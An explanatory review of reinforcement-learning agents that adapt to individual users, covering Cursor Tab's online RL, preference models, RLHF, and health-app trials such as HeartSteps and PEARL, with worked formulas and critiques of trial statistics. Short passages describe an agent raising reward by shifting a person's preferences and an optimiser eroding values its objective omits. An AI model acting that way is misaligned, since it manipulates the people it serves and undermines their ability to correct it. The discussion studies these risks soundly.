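# Can reinforcement-learning agents be trusted to adapt to individual people in real time?

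## How an agent learns a person's preferences while working with them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. It chooses an action, sees what follows and adjusts its later choices. For a long time, researchers applied the method mainly to games and machine control. The systematic review *Reinforcement learning for personalization* records that developers have since used it in systems that deal with people, such as news sites and tutoring software, hoping that a single program will learn to behave differently towards each user.

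For example, the code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and she either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post from the company, explains how the model learns from her response.

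The company first converts her response into a reward, the number that training is meant to maximize. In the simplified version that Jain works through, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so it is worth showing only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The 25% threshold follows entirely from the rewards. It amounts to the designers' guess at how much a wrong suggestion annoys people, applied equally to everyone.

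The reward then changes the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For Tab the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible suggestion *a* given the state of the code *s*. Training shifts the model's internal numbers θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\cdot R(s,a)\right]$$

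The formula makes a suggestion more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward. It holds only for suggestions that the current policy produced, so after every update the company has to release the new model and collect fresh reactions. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. These are the company's own figures, and they imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

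### What the agent maximises

Tab's loop is one case of a general scheme. At each step *t* the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward *R*ₜ. The standard objective is the expected sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right]$$

where the expectation averages over the chance in the person's behaviour and in the agent's own choices. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor: at 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The number of future steps that the agent takes into account is its optimisation horizon. *Reinforcement learning for personalization* gives the example of a video service, which may care less about whether a subscriber watches tonight's recommendation than about whether she still subscribes after many of them.

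A contextual bandit picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the current situation, and sometimes tries others. The method makes the simplifying assumption that an action does not affect the next situation. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a modified bandit used in HeartSteps, a phone app for people with stage I hypertension. Five times a day, the agent decided whether to send a suggestion to get moving. Its reward was the logarithm of the number of steps the person took in the next half hour. The designers also accounted for the delayed harm of sending too many suggestions, which a pure bandit would ignore.

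An agent must sometimes try options other than the one it currently rates best, which is called exploration, because an option that did badly on its first few tries would otherwise never be tried again. HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the agent had learned. The drawback for the person is that she sometimes gets the option the agent rates as worse.

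### Learning from comparisons

A step count or a keypress converts easily into a number. Tone, length and taste do not, and people often find it easier to say which of two things they like better than to score either. The usual way of turning such choices into a reward is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

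$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone chooses an assistant's short answer over its long one 75% of the time, and over an answer laid out as a table 90% of the time. In the model, the short answer then scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the long one, and ln 9, or about 2.20, higher than the table. The model can use these gaps to predict her choice between the long answer and the table, even if she has never compared them. The long answer scores 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10 higher than the table, so she should choose it 75% of the time.

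The model is useful because it can fill in these unseen comparisons, but that depends on whether her preferences can be ranked on a single scale. If someone prefers the short answer to the long one, the long one to the table, and the table to the short one, no set of scores can represent their preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction to a single score and preferences without cycles as the reason for using game-theoretic methods that don't require it.

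With real data a program adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Training then moves the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for straying from the policy it started with. Christiano and colleagues proposed this two-step recipe in 2017, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution of the second step:

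$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

Here π^ref is the starting policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of τ greatly affects the result. Suppose an assistant began by giving short and long answers equally often. With τ = 1, it ends up giving this person short answers 75% of the time, matching how often she chose them. With τ = 0.5, it gives her short answers 90% of the time, and with τ = 0.1, she gets one long answer for every 59,049 short ones. If she wanted a long answer one time in four, she would almost never get one with τ = 0.1.

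Ordinary chatbots learned from comparisons in this way, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the comparisons come from various paid or recruited labellers, that one reward model summarises them all, and that the company often deploys the trained chatbot unchanged after training. The chatbot therefore reflects the labellers' preferences rather than those of the person using it.

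### Three meanings of "real time"

Developers who want the system to go on learning during use describe at least three different arrangements as adapting in real time.

The simplest way for an agent to learn a person's preferences is to keep notes that it reads before acting. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* with an invented user called Kate. On the first day, Kate asks for a drink. The agent has no note about her taste, so it asks, and she chooses Coke. On the second day, she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke again. She says she prefers tea when sleepy, and the agent adds this exception to its notes. On the third day, the agent brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee, so she corrects it and it updates the notes again. Each correction takes effect at her next request, without any change to the language model's weights,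 the numbers set by training.

In per-user learning, one person's data changes the policy the agent applies to that person. HeartSteps ran a separate bandit for each participant. Each bandit started from the same estimates, taken from a pilot study, and updated every night on its own participant's steps. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable method that updates a language model's weights using the user's replies. After each reply, the program runs the same model again with the reply inserted as a hint, and compares the probability of each word in the original answer with and without the hint. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the extra words are less probable with the hint, so the update makes the model less likely to produce them. The researchers tested personalisation on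 programs that simulated users.

Pooled learning combines many people's data into one shared model. Tab learns this way, and Jain says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect its data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, the same company's coding agent, gets a new version as often as every five hours.

An agent can update quickly without adapting to the individual, a distinction the phrase "real time" tends to blur. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If a programmer rejects a suggestion in the morning, the updated model she gets by lunchtime reflects all users' reactions, of which hers is only one, and it may suit her less well than the old model did. Its suggestions still vary with her work because it reads her code, but it hasn't learned from her in particular. *Reinforcement learning for personalization*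 describes a trade-off between training a separate agent for each person and sharing data among similar users. Separate agents handle differences between people naturally, but each may need more data than one person will ever supply. Sharing data speeds up learning, but it can also cause negative transfer, where users are less similar than the designers thought and the shared policy is worse for each of them than a policy of their own.

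Only some of these systems use reinforcement learning in the strict sense, where a person's response becomes a reward and the policy changes to earn more of it. Tab does, and so does HeartSteps, since a bandit problem is a special case of reinforcement learning. Kate's assistant does not, because it writes notes and follows them without any reward driving the change. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues is a borderline case. Nobody assigns a reward, but the change in each word's probability takes the place of a reward signal in the update, and they prove that the procedure maximises the user's hidden reward under idealised assumptions about how users respond. The difference matters to the user when something goes wrong, because a false note can be fixed by deleting one line, while unwanted behaviour stored in the weights takes further training to remove.

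### What a choice reveals

Kate's "I prefer tea when I am sleepy" is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want in a survey, an instruction or a rating. The programmer's press of the Tab key is a revealed preference, which the system infers from what she does. Both are imperfect evidence of what people want. Kate's first answer, Coke, was true but left out the exception that mattered a day later. A programmer may accept a mediocre suggestion because fixing it is quicker than typing.

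To infer a reward from either kind of evidence, the agent needs a model of how people's wants produce their behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the popular one, the Boltzmann model. Each option has a hidden utility, which the person perceives with some error, and the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its utility. A constant sets how consistent the person is, from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. With two options, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lindner (2023), in a summary of *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, says researchers usually also assume that a person has fixed preferences and acts on them rationally, apart from random error at a constant rate.

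Suppose someone has made forty comparisons and picked the short answer thirty times. She may always prefer short answers and slip now and then, as the model assumes. Or she may make no slips but want long answers to questions about her health, which were a quarter of the forty. Or she might have wanted short answers for the first thirty comparisons and long ones ever since. The model arrives at the same gap of 1.10 and the same policy in all three cases. That policy is wrong for about one question in four in the health case, and for every question from now on in the last case. The order of the choices and the topics of the questions could distinguish the cases, but a model with one fixed score per option ignores both.

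In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Their position paper reports no experiments. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds an argument about systematic error: if the standard Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour even when researchers know their aims, it cannot correctly infer those aims from behaviour either. Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers still use the standard model largely because it keeps the learning problem manageable. A richer model has more to estimate from the same few choices, so an agent using it is more likely to mistake a chance choice for a preference.

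### The case for adapting during use

One reason for an agent to keep learning, despite these difficulties, is that people differ. If a developer instead asks people what they want and builds a fixed system from their answers, a setting that is right on average may be right for few of them. People also give feedback differently, depending on their personality and how much they already know about the task.

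People also cannot specify everything they want beforehand. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that leaving things out can do harm. In their model, a person values several things, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that more of one thing requires less of another. An agent that keeps maximising its objective will draw resources away from whatever was left out. Under certain conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, by any given margin. Roughly, the conditions are that no single thing can increase or decrease without limit unless the person's overall utility falls, and that the omitted things can decrease far enough.

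Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two into the objective because the others are harder to measure. Overall utility rises for a while, flattens out and then drops quickly, so an early evaluation of the feed would have been favourable. Their theorem concerns optimisation that goes on indefinitely, so it does not show that any particular product has passed the turning point. They also show that if a person can revise the objective at regular intervals, the agent can produce value for that person even on pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour. This is a theoretical argument for interaction, and it requires somebody to notice in time what the current objective leaves out.

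People also find out what they want by trying things. Kate could hardly have listed her exceptions on the first day, and she thought of one only after being served a Coke at the wrong moment. Preferences also change, and Liang and colleagues have a small proof about how this affects an agent. If a person's preferences change *K* times over *T* requests, an agent that asks questions beforehand but never takes correction afterwards makes a number of mistakes proportional to *T*. The requests don't show when a preference has changed, and the agent's notes still look complete, so it has no reason to ask again. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes at most about *K* mistakes. With three changes in a thousand requests, that means about three mistakes instead of a fixed share of the thousand. The proof assumes that the person speaks up at the first mistake and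 that the correction reveals what would have been right, which is a lot to expect of someone making a simple request.

These arguments establish that adapting can help. Trials are needed to show whether it works better than a decent questionnaire, and some have been run with health apps. Across the field, there has been less evidence than the number of systems would suggest. *Reinforcement learning for personalization* found no upward trend in the share of studies that compared their method with another or evaluated it realistically, and most of the algorithms it catalogued had been used only once. Simulation is a poor substitute for trials because people are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues, who train coding agents, remark that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

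### Four tests of trust

A rising reward is thus not enough to show that an agent deserves trust. Four further things have to be true of it.

Before crediting an agent with adapting to a person, researchers need to rule out chance. Agents that explore make random choices and learn from the results, and the outcome can look like personal insight. Ghosh and colleagues checked this for HeartSteps. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the agent's forecast pointed the same way on at least roughly nine days in ten, in 17 cases towards sending the suggestion. The researchers then reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the same users for whom suggestions made no difference. About a fifth of those runs produced more than 18 such patterns, so chance could explain the total. The evidence looks stronger for the 17 users who seemed to benefit, since no simulated run reached that number.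 Taken individually, 13 of the 18 patterns were very unlikely to have arisen by chance, but the other five might well have.

The agent's behaviour also has to change when the person's preferences do. A preference shift is any change over time in what a person wants or how they judge outcomes, whatever the cause, and the useful measure is how many mistakes the agent makes before it catches up. If the person with forty comparisons switched to long answers, she would have to choose them another 21 times before a model that weighs all her choices equally predicted that she prefers them. Giving old choices less weight speeds this up, but an agent that relies on less data is more easily misled by chance. Improving the agent on one of these two tests will often worsen it on the other.

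The agent must also not change the person to make them easier to satisfy. Reward can rise because the agent has adapted to the person or because the person's preferences have drifted towards ones the agent can easily satisfy, and the rewards alone don't show which happened. An objective has an influence incentive when the best way to score well on it includes changing the person. This problem is most acute for recommendation feeds.

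Finally, the person has to be able to notice what the agent is doing and correct it. Kate can see that the drink is wrong and say so. The programmer can reject a suggestion, but she can't see or undo what the shared model has learned from everyone else. A HeartSteps participant was in an even worse position. If the agent had wrongly concluded that suggestions didn't help her in the evenings, she would have noticed only that her phone stayed quiet.

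## Health apps that learn which prompts work for whom

Exercise apps are a good place to compare a learning agent with a questionnaire as ways of choosing messages, because an activity tracker counts the user's steps under either method. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a trial in which Google made this comparison among users of its Fitbit trackers. Between February and June 2024, the researchers enrolled 13,463 US adults who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days. The control group got only the Fitbit app's ordinary notifications. The other three groups also got one message a day encouraging them to move, from a shared library of about 155, and differed only in how the system chose the message and its timing.

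Every message belonged to one of six themes: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit and prioritisation. The themes come from a theory that people act when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. The system chose a theme and a sending time, either 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave it 12 possible actions. It then drew the wording at random from that theme. Unlike the HeartSteps agent, it could not choose to send nothing.

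In the random group, each action had a one-in-twelve chance every day. In the survey-based group, the chances depended on a questionnaire that participants filled in at the start. It scored each theme from 1 to 5, and a low score meant the theme was an obstacle to exercise. The system subtracted each score from 5 and drew themes in proportion to the results. For example, someone who scores 2 on planning, 4 on ability and 3 on the other four themes has obstacle scores of 3 for planning, 1 for ability and 2 for each of the rest. These add up to 12, so a quarter of her messages are about planning and a twelfth are about ability. Participants could also name a preferred time of day, and got about 70% of their messages at that time. These chances stayed the same for all 60 days.

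### How the agent chose

The adaptive group's messages came from a contextual bandit. Its reward compared a person's steps in the 24 hours after a message with her usual steps, meaning her average in the month before the trial for the same starting time and the same kind of day (weekday or weekend):

$$r=\frac{\text{steps after the message}-\text{usual steps}}{\text{usual steps}}$$

If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the agent receives a reward of 0.1. It receives 0.2 for the same 500 extra steps from someone who usually walks 2,500. The agent maximised the total reward over all participants, so it gained more when the least active people walked extra steps.

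Each night a program predicted the reward of each of the 12 actions for every participant. It used her age, her 20 survey answers, her walking before the trial, and her steps, messages and ratings over the past week. By 5 a.m. it had chosen either the action with the highest predicted reward or, for exploration, a random one.

The predictions came from a pooled model, which the team retrained every week on all the adaptive group's data so far. Earlier policies had chosen the actions in those data, so the team weighted each reward by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same action. If the old policy had a 10% chance of sending someone an afternoon planning message and the new one had a 50% chance, the reward that followed the message counted five times. The team checked each new model on data kept back from training before releasing it.

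All participants shared the same model. A participant's history affected her messages only through the data fed into it, and two people with the same data would have got the same recommendation. PEARL therefore tested whether pooled learning can distinguish well between people and situations, but not whether an agent can learn about an individual over time.

### What the step counts showed

Average step counts rose in every group, even among people who got no extra messages. The control group went from 5,660 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month, perhaps because spring was approaching or because they had just joined an exercise study. The useful comparison is therefore between the groups' increases. The adaptive group's average rose by 676 steps a day that month, and the control group's by 390. Using a regression on the individual records, Lee and colleagues estimated the difference at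 296 steps.

| Adaptive group's extra gain in daily steps over | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 296 | 210 |
| Random group | 218 | 147 |
| Survey-based group | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month, but only the difference from the control group remained so in the second. The random and survey-based groups did not clearly beat the control group in either month, with estimated gains of 58 to 78 steps over it.

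The second month matters most because Lee and colleagues had made it the trial's main test. They named four primary comparisons: random against control, adaptive against random, survey-based against random, and adaptive against survey-based. None was significant. In the abstract, they present the 210-step gain over the control group under the prespecified analyses, but that comparison was not one of the four.

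The advantage may have lasted into the second month. The standard errors in the paper are compatible with a true advantage over random messages of anywhere from about −15 to +309 steps. They also imply that the trial would usually have missed a true difference of 147 steps, since the difference had to be about 230 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect may not have faded at all. A separate model of all 60 days estimated that the adaptive group's lead over the control group shrank by 0.6 steps a day, but the data were also compatible with a growing lead. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent did worse over time because its reward covered only the next 24 hours and took no account of habits or of whether people stayed engaged. This is plausible, and a trial with a longer optimisation horizon could test it.

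The paper also describes the agent's exploration inconsistently. It defines ε as the probability of picking an action at random and gives it as 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most of the "personalised" messages random. But it also states that a lower ε means more exploration, which makes sense only if ε is the probability of following the model. In that case, 20% to 30% of the messages were random. The results favour this second reading. To produce the average gain of 218 steps in the first month, each message the model chose would have had to add about 300 steps more than a random message if the model chose 70% to 80% of the messages, and some 700 to 1,100 more if it chose only 20% to 30%. Even 300 is a lot, given that random messages added only about 78 steps compared with no messages.

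The analysis also covers only 7,711 of the 13,463 people enrolled, which is 57%, although the paper gives 68%. Of the rest, 1,522 withdrew, 1,511 had too few days of step data, and the others were excluded for reasons such as walking more than 8,000 steps a day. The data were not missing purely at random. The analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of both the adaptive and survey-based groups, so uneven losses are more of a concern when comparing the adaptive group with the control group than with the survey-based group. About 86% of those analysed were women, and all already owned a Fitbit.

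The team registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov retrospectively, so the entry does not prove that they chose the four main comparisons in advance. They are unlikely to have chosen them to flatter the result, since all four were unfavourable to the team. Google has a commercial interest, and the five investigators who designed and ran the trial also analysed it, though they did not know who was in which group when they first processed the data. An independent repeat of the trial would be useful.

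### What participants said and what the agent used

Choosing messages by questionnaire worked no better than choosing them at random. The questionnaire group gained about 20 fewer steps than the random group in the first month and 12 more in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed rule cannot adapt to people whose circumstances change from day to day.

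There are simpler explanations. The questionnaire only shifted the odds of getting each kind of message. The woman in the example got planning messages 25% of the time, compared with 17% if the choice had been random. The questionnaire also asked about obstacles to exercise, and the designers assumed that people want to hear about the obstacles they report. This assumption seems to have failed for physical opportunity, one of the themes that the survey-based group got most often. Participants rated these messages worst, and their comments suggest that many recommended pavements or stairs that weren't there. Recommending the pavement is a poor response to someone who has truthfully said she has nowhere to walk. The result therefore counts against one rule for turning answers into messages, but it doesn't tell us much about whether to ask people which messages they would like. PEARL never acted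 directly on that kind of stated preference, except for the time of day.

The model's ranking of features also casts some doubt on the idea that continual adaptation made the difference. The three most influential features were a person's walking before the trial, her weight and her age, none of which the agent had to update during the 60 days. The most influential changing feature, the previous day's steps, ranked lower. Perhaps a policy learned once from a few weeks of data and then frozen would have done as well. No group in PEARL received such a policy, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of learning from data from the benefit of continuing to learn. The ranking is only a hint, though, because it measures how much each feature improved the model's fit, and a feature can do that without changing which message anyone gets. For example, prior walking could improve the fit simply because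 someone who barely walked last month can double her steps fairly easily, whichever message she gets.

Participants could also rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 5,514 of them rated 92,945 messages. They liked 90% of the messages about ability and 79% of those about physical opportunity. The model used these ratings, but they were not among its important features. Even so, after favouring messages about perceived benefit and planning in the first week, the agent shifted towards ability. Over the whole trial, it sent 10% more ability messages than the random group got. Steps and ratings therefore both pointed to ability as the best theme for people in general.

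For an individual, ratings and step counts could easily disagree, and the reward then followed the step count. If someone pressed thumbs-down on every afternoon message but walked further on those days, the reward favoured sending them more afternoon messages. The button had a small influence on the agent at most, although it looks like a way to correct it. The person could still dismiss a message or turn off the app's notifications altogether.

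The reward also measured only steps, which are just one thing people might want from exercise. It would fall if someone swam instead of walking or rested a sore knee. Steps were still a reasonable measure of the shared aim, because the participants had volunteered for a study meant to get them moving. But a rise in steps is evidence that the messages worked, and only indirect evidence that they suited the person.

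The exit survey provides the best direct evidence that the messages suited people. In the adaptive group, 37% of respondents rated the messages favourably for customisation and relevance, compared with 27% in the random group and 24% in the survey-based group. However, only about three in ten members of the adaptive group answered, and people who disliked the messages may have been less likely to respond. In the control group, 11% of respondents also rated the customisation favourably, although they had never received the messages.

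### Could chance produce the same patterns?

PEARL compared group averages, which don't show whether the agent worked well for a particular person. HeartSteps had a separate agent for each participant, so Ghosh and colleagues could apply their test for chance patterns to individuals.

All 91 participants wore a tracker for a week. In the second week, the app sent activity suggestions with a fixed probability of 25%, and after that the agent took over. It used the following model of the reward:

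$$R_t=g(S_t)^\top\alpha+A_t\,f(S_t)^\top\beta+\varepsilon_t$$

The first term predicts the person's steps from her situation, whether or not she gets a suggestion. *A*ₜ is 1 if the agent sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, so the second term is the extra steps the suggestion causes. This effect may depend on where she is, how much she uses the app, how irregular her walking has been at that time of day, and how many prompts she has had lately. The last term is noise. After each nightly update of β, the agent predicted the benefit of a suggestion in each situation, subtracted an allowance for the burden of too many messages, and divided the result by its uncertainty.

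Ghosh and colleagues looked for two patterns in these forecasts. In the first, the forecast stayed on the same side of zero nearly all the time, as if the agent had learned that suggestions always or never help this person. In the second, the forecast was nearly always higher in one kind of situation than in another, such as at home than elsewhere. They scored each participant on each pattern by the share of days on which it held. If there was nothing to learn, the score should be around 0.5, and they flagged anyone who scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

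The researchers compared these scores with those from their 500 simulated replays, in which suggestions made no difference. To build the replays, they fitted the reward equation to each participant's real data and set β to zero, which is the null hypothesis. They then replayed the participant's 90 days with the same locations, weather and leftover noise from the fit, while the agent started afresh, made its own random choices and learned from the simulated steps. For the second pattern, they removed only the part of β tied to the feature being tested, so that a suggestion could still help, but by the same amount at home and elsewhere.

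For the first pattern, chance could not explain the 17 consistently positive forecasts. It could explain the only other flagged participant, whose forecast was consistently negative, because all 500 replays produced more than one such person. When suggestions do nothing, this agent easily drifts towards not sending them, probably because the allowance for burden pushes the forecast below zero whenever the benefit is nil. If the agent had stopped sending suggestions to a participant, that alone would have been poor evidence that it had learned something about her.

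The second pattern gave clearer results. For 39 of the 60 participants with enough data, the forecast benefit depended consistently on how irregular their walking had been at that time of day, and was usually larger when it had been regular. No replay produced nearly that many such participants. Seven of 12 participants showed the pattern for location, also more than in any replay. For app use, four of 43 did, fewer than chance alone tended to produce. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers, who had expected app use to matter, reconsider how they define it.

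Some individual results were just as clear. One participant's forecasts were positive throughout, which happened in none of her 500 replays. Another's were always higher when his walking had been regular, which happened in only one of his replays.

These results are better evidence that an agent personalises than a chart of its forecasts, but the test rules out only one source of luck, the agent's own random choices. It assumes that the reward equation is correct and that a person responds in the same way throughout, which would be wrong if she got tired of the messages after a month. The analysis left out HeartSteps participants who were seldom available for a suggestion, because the estimates for them were unreliable. The test also doesn't compare the agent with a simpler system, so it cannot show that anyone walked more because of the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call their work exploratory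 and leave agents that pool data across users, such as PEARL's, to future work.

### Two smaller trials

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a more striking effect than PEARL's. The trial, DIAMANTE, followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got daily text messages chosen by a bandit algorithm, another got random messages from the same collection, and a control group got only a weekly question about their mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group.

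The percentages look less impressive next to the step counts. In the trial's model, the adaptive group started at 3,197 steps a day and gained 606, while the random group started at 3,698 and gained 59. They finished at about 3,803 and 3,757, a difference of 46 steps. The adaptive group had mostly caught up from a low start, and groups that happen to start low tend to rise anyway. The adaptive group also received about 18% more texts. In both groups, "no message" could replace either of the two daily texts, and the bandit chose that option much less often than random selection did. Some of the effect may therefore come from the number of messages rather than how well they suited each person. Aguilera and colleagues had planned for 276 participants, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. Among the 105 people they recruited online, the adaptive group's trend did not differ significantly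 from either of the others. The clear differences came from the 63 clinic patients, about 21 per group.

In the REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), 60 people with type 2 diabetes received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For 29 of them, an agent composed a daily text from elements such as a positive or negative tone, a mention of loved ones or a report on the past week's doses. The agent's reward was the share of that day's doses taken. The other 31 got no motivational texts. Over six months, the first group took 74.3% of their doses and the second 67.7%. After adjustment for initial differences between the groups, the gap grew from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1.

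Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that this design cannot separate the effect of personalising the texts from the effect of sending any at all. An exploratory analysis of their data suggests that personalisation made little difference for many patients, since 16 of the 29 took their pills equally well whatever kind of text they got. Of these trials, only PEARL and DIAMANTE provide evidence on whether choosing messages adaptively works better than choosing them at random. In PEARL, by far the larger of the two, adaptive choice worked better for a month, but it is uncertain whether it did after that.

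### Borrowing from other people's data

All of these agents have little data about any one person. A PEARL participant got about 60 messages, or five for each of the 12 actions if they were spread evenly. If her step count typically varies by 2,000 from one day to the next, her average over five days is uncertain by about 900 steps, which is several times larger than any effect the trial found. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why this problem is common in health apps. A prompt usually has a small effect on what someone does next, while her mood, company and stress, which the app cannot observe, have large effects. Her response may also change as she tires of the prompts.

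To ease the trade-off between separate agents and shared data, Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, propose a compromise called IntelligentPooling. It splits the way person *i* responds into a part that everybody shares and a personal deviation:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{\text{pop}}+u_i$$

Everyone's data inform the shared part, and the deviation starts at zero and grows as the person's own data call for it. How fast it grows depends on how much people seem to differ. Tomkins and colleagues work this out for a case with two users and a single quantity to estimate, such as the extra steps that a message produces. Their estimate for the first user can be written as

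$$\mu_1=\frac{Y_1+\kappa m}{S_1+\kappa},\qquad m=\frac{\gamma Y_2}{S_2+\gamma\delta},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma\delta\,(S_2+\gamma\delta)}{S_2(1-\gamma^2)+\gamma\delta}$$

In this example, *S* is the number of messages a user has had, and *Y* is the total number of extra steps that followed them. *m* is the program's guess based only on the other user's results, and the program gives that guess as much weight as κ messages. The constant δ measures how noisy the data are. The important quantity is γ, which ranges from 0 if people have nothing in common to 1 if they are all the same.

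Suppose a newcomer has had five messages and walked 400 extra steps after each, on average. The only other user has had 100 messages and averaged 50. With δ at 10, the formula gives these estimates for the newcomer, first after her five messages and then after 100, if she keeps up the same average:

| Assumption about the two users | After 5 messages | After 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common (γ near 0) | 400 | 400 |
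| γ = 0.5 | 186 | 377 |
| γ = 0.9 | 86 | 307 |
| Identical (γ near 1) | 61 | 214 |

With γ at 0.5, the program initially gives her first five results little weight, then gives them more later. If it treats the two users as identical, its estimate for her never gets near her true figure, and it also estimates that each message adds 214 steps for the other user, when his average is 50. The designers don't have to guess γ, because the program regularly re-estimates how much people differ, using the value that makes everyone's recorded rewards most probable.

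In simulations built from an earlier exercise study, each with 32 users, IntelligentPooling had on average 26% lower regret (the reward lost by not taking the best action) than the best existing alternative. In one version, half of the users benefited from messages most of the time and the other half rarely did. A fully pooled agent sent messages to the two halves at nearly the same rate, 49% and 46% of the time. Agents that learned from each user separately sent them 65% and 49% of the time, and IntelligentPooling sent them 59% and 36% of the time. When all users were alike, full pooling did very well.

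Tomkins and colleagues also tried the method in a live trial with ten people, starting with data from ten earlier participants. The more data someone supplied, the more their messages differed from those a fully pooled agent would have sent, though with ten people the trend was weak. A fully pooled agent might have sent one participant too many suggestions. The pilot showed that the method runs in practice and treats people differently, but it was far too small to show that they were better off.

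PEARL's agent had no equivalent of *u*. It could tell people apart by their age, weight and walking, but if two participants matched on these and responded differently, it could not learn this, however long they stayed. An average gain of 200 steps can hide such differences. Trella and colleagues recommend that designers also report results for users at the 25th percentile, which are more likely to show when a policy suits most people but not everyone. They were preparing an app that encourages toothbrushing, with 140 decisions per user, and recommend running such checks in simulation first, because the rules of a registered trial forbid changing the algorithm after the trial begins.

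## Exoskeletons, vehicles and other machines that adapt to their operator

An agent that learns from one person at a time should do well with a powered exoskeleton, a frame with motors that move or push the wearer's joints, because the feedback comes quickly and is about exactly what the agent controls. The wearer feels a bad setting within a few steps, and can try two settings in a row and say which is better. PEARL's agent, by contrast, waited a day to see how many steps followed a message, and the recipient could hardly tell whether the message had made a difference.

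### Choosing between two ways of walking

Engineers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, which they estimate from her breathing. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these measurements are slow and noisy, which often makes the procedure impractical for elderly people and people who have trouble walking. The procedure also leaves out comfort. *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Thatte, Duan and Geyer, 2017) had already proposed tuning such devices from the user's preferences instead, partly because a good setting is hard to specify.

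In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used wearers' preferences to adjust the gait of Atalante, an exoskeleton that does the walking for its wearer. The wearer walks with one setting, then another, and says which she prefers or that she can't tell. She can also ask for a change, such as a longer step, and the program records this as a preference for the setting she asked for. It then updates its estimate of how much she would like each setting and picks the next one to try.

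The 2020 version of the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, with an added constant for how noisy her choices are. It assumes that the hidden utility changes smoothly from one setting to the next. If she prefers a 16 cm step to a 10 cm step, the program's estimates for 15 and 17 cm rise too, so it can learn from few answers. To choose the next setting, the program draws one possible utility curve at random, favouring curves that fit her answers so far, and proposes the setting at that curve's peak. Early on, the curves differ widely and so do the proposals. As her answers accumulate, the peaks move closer together and the program explores less.

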